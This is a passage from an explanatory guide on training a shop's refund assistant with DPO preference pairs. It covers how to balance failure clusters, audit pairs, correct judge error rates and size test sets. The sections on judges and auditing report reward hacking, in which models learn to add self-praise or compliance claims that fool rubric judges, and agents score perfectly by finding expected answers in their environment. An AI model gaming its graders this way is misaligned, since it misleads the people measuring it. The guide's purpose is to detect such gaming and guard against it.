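Since these are implicit rewards, the 6.8% shows which way training shifted the odds, not how often the model would write the wrong answer. Even with the reverse pairs, the average margin under the new prompts was close to zero.

Other tests show that corrections alone also damaged behaviour outside the training data:

| Test | Before training | Corrections only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
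| Following instructions, first turn | 85.72 | 87.21 | 87.93 |
| Following instructions, second turn | 78.07 | 75.78 | 79.15 |
| Following instructions, third turn | 69.45 | 66.14 | 70.48 |
| Simulated retail support | 43.75 | 36.61 | 43.75 |
| Average answer length on IFBench, in tokens | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

A team that tested only the first turn would have seen an improvement. One would expect a difference shared by many pairs to produce this growth in length. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model wrote more to cover more of the instructions.

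Reverse pairs recovered only part of the loss in a separate experiment on calls to software tools. The score on another simulated retail test fell from 55.7 to 46.1 with corrections alone, and to 50.4 when reverse pairs were added. The proportion of reverse pairs also mattered. On IFBench, the average was 34.39 with corrections alone, 35.46 with one reverse pair for every five ordinary pairs, and 32.82 with three for every ten.

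The shop can make a reverse pair by changing the policy in the prompt. If the retrieved document allows first-time buyers a refund within 60 days, the logged headphones reply is correct and a refusal is wrong. Together, the two pairs teach the model to follow the document it is given.

Yuan and Qian's four kinds of variation serve a similar purpose. One of their failures was an answer that gave the name "Michael J. Fox" where the benchmark expected "Michael Andrew Fox". Training only on that correction might teach a model to use full names everywhere, so Forge also generated questions that asked for a professional name. For the refund failure, the four kinds might look like this:

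| Variation | Purpose | Example | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Repeats the problem in a new setting | A kettle after 45 days | No refund, but store credit |
| Negative | Shows where the correction doesn't apply | Headphones after 12 days | Refund |
| Boundary | Changes the fact that decides the case | Headphones after 30 days, then after 31 | Refund, then store credit |
| Stress | Adds distractions | A 40-day request from a loyal customer with a long story | No refund, but store credit |

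### When one failure replaces another

A model can also avoid one failure by moving towards the opposite one. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) studied this in counselling in *Rolling With Resistance*. When a client argues against changing a harmful habit, the counsellor may fail by giving up on the goal (capitulation) or by lecturing the client (confrontation). The researchers built DPO datasets with the same good replies as chosen responses and different failures as rejected ones, and trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

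Training on pairs that isolated one failure, confrontation, made all three models worse at keeping the conversation on its goal in every repetition, even though the chosen replies were good. Only two of the three became better at respecting the client's position. Instructions in the prompt, without any training, improved respect for the client without making the models worse at keeping to the goal.

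Training against capitulation had no effect. Before training, the models capitulated in only 3% to 8.5% of their replies and confronted the client in 24% to 60%. Chen and colleagues conclude that there was little capitulation to train away. The shop's equivalents are inventing an exception (capitulation) and refusing coldly (confrontation). Before building pairs, the shop should check how often its current model makes each mistake. If an old model wrote most of the invented exceptions in the log, training the new one against them may have little effect.

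### How many pairs should each cluster get?

A dataset that has the same failure frequencies as the log will consist mostly of common failures. In the model above, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so adding pairs to a large cluster improves its ratio only slightly. Moving 150 pairs from a cluster of 950 to a cluster of 50 doubles the small cluster's ratio and lowers the large one's by only 8%.

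An imbalance in the number of comparisons can even reverse what the model learns. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second, the best one, less likely. With 10 comparisons for each pair of answers, DPO gave the best answer a probability of 48%. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and 5 for each other pair, it gave the best answer 21%, the lowest of the three. A language model has far more parameters, but all the failure clusters train the same weights, so many pairs about one failure can undo what the model learns from a few pairs about another.

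In *AudioLens*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort speech recordings into groups. They balanced its DPO pairs across types of error, such as merging two groups or splitting one, to avoid overfitting to a few kinds of mistake, but they don't report results without the balancing.

The shop could also take account of harm. Suppose that it has three clusters and room for 1,000 pairs, and that staff have rated the harm of one failure of each kind:

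| Failure mode | Failures in the log | Harm of each | Pairs by frequency | Pairs by frequency times harm | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention store credit | 400 | 1 | 797 | 333 | 333 |
| Invents an exception | 100 | 5 | 199 | 417 | 333 |
| Reveals another customer's address | 2 | 150 | 4 | 250 | 333 |

Weighting by harm gives invented exceptions the largest share, which fits the shop's priorities. But it also calls for 250 pairs about revealed addresses, and the log has only two such failures. Hundreds of variations on two conversations would mostly teach the model about those two conversations. The shop should cap each cluster's share by the number of distinct cases it can find or write. For the addresses, a better remedy is to stop other customers' records from reaching the model.

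The right shares also change as the model improves. In Yuan and Qian's runs on a benchmark of everyday apps, the most common failure mode was 20 times as frequent as the rarest in the first round of new examples and 6 times as frequent in the last. A team that trains in several rounds should therefore collect and count the new model's failures before building the next set of pairs.

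## How can one tell whether the trained model improved?

Testing the trained model with the same rubric and judge that produced the training pairs is circular. If the judge has a bias, some answers were chosen because of it, and training makes the model more likely to write answers of that kind. The judge then gives the new replies higher scores, whether or not they are better.

Suppose that the shop's judge catches 80% of invented exceptions, but only 30% when the reply adds "this is in line with our refund policy". Before training, 5% of the assistant's late-refund replies contain that sentence. After training, 90% do, and the assistant invents exceptions as often as before:

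| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with an invented exception | 20% | 20% |
| Share of these that the judge catches | 77.5% | 35% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 15.5% | 7% |

By the judge's count, the failure rate has more than halved, but customers receive as many false promises as they did before. (The example assumes that the judge never flags a good reply.)

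### Models that vouch for themselves

Liu and Wang looked for this habit in the policies they had trained with different rubric-based scorers. On a test with 541 prompts, they counted the answers that ended with a summary or self-assessment, and how many of those endings explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions. On a second test, with 1,200 prompts, they counted compliance statements anywhere in the answer, and measured how often the policy broke instructions about capital letters. ReVeR is their own scorer, in two versions, and Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM are older ones:

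| Training and scorer | Closing self-assessments (of 541) | Those that claim compliance | Answers with a compliance statement (of 1,200) | Capital-letter instructions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| DPO, ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 17 | 10% |
| DPO, ReVeR, second version | 16 | 0 | 24 | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning, ReVeR, first version | 15 | 2 | 20 | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning, ReVeR, second version | 23 | 2 | 25 | 4% |
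| Reinforcement learning, Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning, Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 228 | 63% |

Only the last policy picked up the habit on a large scale. The two DPO policies hardly differ from the starting model, but both used ReVeR, whose judge can check a word count by running a short program instead of relying on the answer's own claim. Liu and Wang give no counts for DPO with Rubric-ARM, but its instruction-following score rose slightly, from 72.1 to 73.9, while reinforcement learning with the same scorer lowered it to 63.4, so DPO probably did less harm. One likely reason is that the DPO pairs came from the starting model, which rarely wrote such endings. Pairs from a production log full of stock phrases would offer less protection against the habit.

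The Rubric-ARM policy also had the best score of all eight policies on the chat test Arena-Hard, at 62.0 compared with 52.9 for the starting model. Correcting for style reduced the gain from 9.1 points to 2.5. Because Arena-Hard's judge was not used in training, this drop shows that a new judge can favor the same stylistic habits as the training judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such a bias on purpose. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with a judge that added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer that praised itself. Training raised the model's score on medical questions from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus. On instruction following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bonus and fell to 23.7 with it. Yet the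 self-praising model from the instruction-following experiment scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without the bonus (10.5 against 8.5).

The researchers tried four biases on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. It learned sooner when good answers already tended to show the rewarded habit. On the instruction-following data, it learned to exploit a bias toward certain words after about 116 training steps and a bias toward self-praise after about 478.

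A second judge is most useful if the team follows both scores over time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Claude being stricter could explain a gap between the scores, but a constant difference in strictness can't explain why one fell while the other rose.

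Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly leaving 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step. On science questions, Claude's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with all of them included. These experiments used reinforcement learning. A single round of DPO on fixed pairs gives a model fewer chances to learn what the judge wrongly rewards, but each further round of sampling, scoring and training with the same judge adds more.

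### Auditing the pairs before training

Some of these problems are visible in the training file. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RubricOpt*, describe three measures for auditing preference pairs. A judge that doesn't see the labels scores both answers on several factors, such as completeness or factual grounding. For factor $k$, let $\Delta z_k$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. Then

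$$\mu_k=\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_k],\qquad C_k=P(\Delta z_k\neq 0),\qquad P_k=P(\Delta z_k>0).$$

The first is the average contrast, the second is the share of pairs that contrast on the factor at all, and the third is the share whose contrast agrees with the label. For 1,000 of the shop's pairs, with marks of 0 or 1, an audit might give:

| Factor | Average contrast | Pairs that contrast | Pairs that agree with the label |
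|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only what the refund policy allows | 0.56 | 60% | 58% |
| Acknowledges the customer's disappointment | −0.30 | 50% | 10% |
| States that it follows the policy | 0.35 | 45% | 40% |

The pairs train the intended behaviour on promises, but they also favour less sympathetic replies and replies that assert their own reliability. The rubric doesn't cover these assertions, and the shop would find the preference for them only by looking for it. A plain text search can measure it without a judge, whereas an audit by the original judge would repeat that judge's mistakes.

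Chen and colleagues applied the measures to 38,173 pairs from the human-labelled HelpSteer3 dataset, using scores from 0 to 4. The last column covers only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 164 characters:

| Factor | Average contrast | Pairs that contrast | Pairs that agree with the label | Average contrast, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.156 | 47.4% | 30.4% | 0.097 |
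| Clarity | 0.143 | 39.5% | 26.1% | 0.076 |
| Valid reasoning | 0.091 | 14.6% | 10.3% | 0.079 |
| Factual grounding | 0.087 | 14.9% | 9.9% | 0.094 |

The agreement figures look low because they include ties. The chosen answer scored higher in 71% of the pairs that contrast on reasoning. More importantly, about 85% of the pairs provide no information about reasoning or facts. Nearly half of the contrast in clarity disappears when the two answers are similar in length, so a model trained on these pairs may partly learn to write longer answers. The scores came from Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the study. A second judge agreed with it in 74% of the comparisons where neither recorded a tie, averaged over the eight factors, but factual grounding had only seven such comparisons.

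The researchers kept all the pairs, so the study doesn't show whether filtering them by these measures improves a model. They instead added the rubric's text to the prompts during DPO, gradually withdrew it and tested the model without it. The results were mixed. On one dataset, Qwen3-4B averaged 50.0 on seven tests with this method and 48.2 with ordinary DPO, but it had scored 51.6 before this training. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the method scored 9.6 points higher than ordinary DPO with Qwen3-8B and 8 points lower with Mistral-7B.

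The trained model then revised one clause of its own rubric. Chen and colleagues continued training two copies, one with the revised rubric and one with the old. The score on the hard reasoning tasks rose from 15.0 to 17.8 with the revised rubric, but it rose to 18.1 with the old one, so the gain is not evidence that the revision helped. A team that changes its pairs should also train a second model on the old pairs for just as long. The revision also drew on feedback from questions in the final test, so even its gain on another test, MT-Bench, may not carry over to new questions.

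### Building the test set

The shop should set its test cases aside before it builds any pairs. It could start by splitting the log by time, training on traces up to the end of August and testing on September's, which resembles how it will use the model. It should also remove from the test set any customer who appears in the training data, because someone who asked about headphones in August may ask about the same ones in September. Variations written from a training failure should stay in the training data.

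The team should then split September's cases in two, using one part to adjust the judge's instructions, the minimum score gap or $\beta$, and keeping the other for a single final test, because scores on cases used for tuning can be misleadingly high. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge whose instructions were tuned on 15 cases matched human labels 80% of the time on those cases but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. In another, agents scored 100% after finding the expected answers in their working environment, but 68.1% once they could no longer access them.

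The final test needs several kinds of cases:

| Cases | Question |
|---|---|
| New late-refund requests | Does the assistant invent fewer exceptions? |
| Expired warranties and other rules | Does it invent fewer exceptions there as well? |
| Refunds that the policy allows | Does it now refuse too much? |
| Failure modes that the pairs didn't target | Have any of them become more common? |
| A random sample of all requests | Has a new kind of failure appeared? |

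Staff should compare the old and new models' replies to some of these cases in random order, without knowing which model wrote each reply and with the refund policy and order record in view. They should judge each criterion as well as give an overall preference, because Airbnb's most helpful model had worse citations than the baseline.

A language model can grade the rest, preferably one unrelated to the judge that scored the pairs. It should also be unrelated to the model that wrote the corrections, because *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. In *Autorubric* (2026), the training judge measured a gain of 0.039, while an independent judge measured 0.023. The test had only 81 prompts, though, and the second judge graded newly generated answers, so chance may explain the difference. The team should also keep the rubric unchanged during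 the comparison, because *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that rubric edits which pass benchmark checks can still shift a judge's preferences outside those benchmarks.

Reporting every criterion separately makes false positives more likely. With eight independent criteria and a 5% significance level, there is a 34% chance that at least one will seem to change when none has. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this. One of them, Holm's procedure, would require the smallest of the eight p-values to be at most 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Such corrections make it easier to miss real harm. The shop could choose invented exceptions as its main measure in advance, and treat a possible decline on any other criterion as a reason to read more replies.

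### Correcting the judge's count

A team can correct a judge's failure rate if it knows how often the judge makes mistakes. Let $s$ be the share of real failures that the judge flags and $f$ the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. The correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) then amounts to

$$\text{true failure rate}=\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{s-f}.$$

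People have to label a random sample of each model's replies to estimate $s$ and $f$. In the example at the start, the judge flagged 7% of the new assistant's replies. If the shop divides by the 77.5% it measured on the old assistant, it estimates a failure rate of $7/77.5=9\%$. Dividing by the new assistant's correct figure of 35% gives 20%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's errors can reverse a comparison between two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($s-f$ was about 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), so no single pair of error rates fitted both models. A shared correction divides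 the gap between the raw marks by one value of $s-f$, which widens the gap without changing its direction.

A method called PPI++ did better. It takes the average of the human labels for each model and adjusts it based on how much the judge's average on the full test differs from its average on the labelled sample. It put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the estimate that looks best.

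### How many cases does the test need?

Suppose that the old assistant invents an exception in 10% of late-refund replies, and the shop wants to be able to detect a fall to 7%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If each model answers different requests, the number of requests per model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.07\times0.93)}{0.03^2}\approx 1{,}353.$$

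Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same requests and analysing the difference on each one. This removes much of the variation that comes from some requests being harder than others. Suppose that both assistants fail on 4% of requests, only the old one fails on 6% and only the new one on 3%. The variance of the difference is then $0.06+0.03-0.03^2=0.0891$, and the shop needs

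$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.0891}{0.03^2}\approx 778.$$

With 200 shared requests, the smallest fall it could reliably detect would be about 6 points. The table compares four designs. The third assumes that half of the variance in the second comes from chance differences between replies to the same request:

| Design | Requests | Replies to grade |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests for each model | 2,706 | 2,706 |
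| The same requests for both | 778 | 1,556 |
| The same requests, four replies from each model | 486 | 3,888 |
| Different requests, with a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good replies | 6,244 | 6,244 |

Repeated sampling helps when late-refund requests are scarce and grading is cheap. The last row assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes with both models. These mistakes shrink the measured fall from 3 points to 2.25, which more than doubles the number of requests the shop needs.

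All these figures treat the requests as independent. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the usual formula gave. The formula also understates the error when several requests come from one customer or are variations on one failure. If every customer supplies two requests and the two results have a correlation of 0.5, the shop needs 1.5 times as many requests, or about 1,170 instead of 778.

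### Releasing the model in stages

Even a good test set can miss problems that appear only in live use. The shop could first run the new assistant on live requests without sending its replies, then let it answer 5% of customers, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. It should assign customers at random and keep the old assistant running for the rest, because a sale or a late delivery van could change the complaint rate under both assistants.

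The early stages can catch only large problems. Suppose the shop will go back to the old assistant if staff find an invented exception in 15 or more of the first 100 late-refund replies. The chance of going back is 92% if the true rate is 20%, but only 7% if the rate is 10%, which would mean that training achieved nothing. The shop should set such a limit before the release and store the old model with its prompts and search settings so that it can restore them all at once.

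Some harm takes weeks to appear, since a customer may complain only when a promised refund fails to arrive. Going back to the old assistant doesn't undo promises the new one has already made. In the first stage, staff could therefore approve every message that promises a refund before it goes out.
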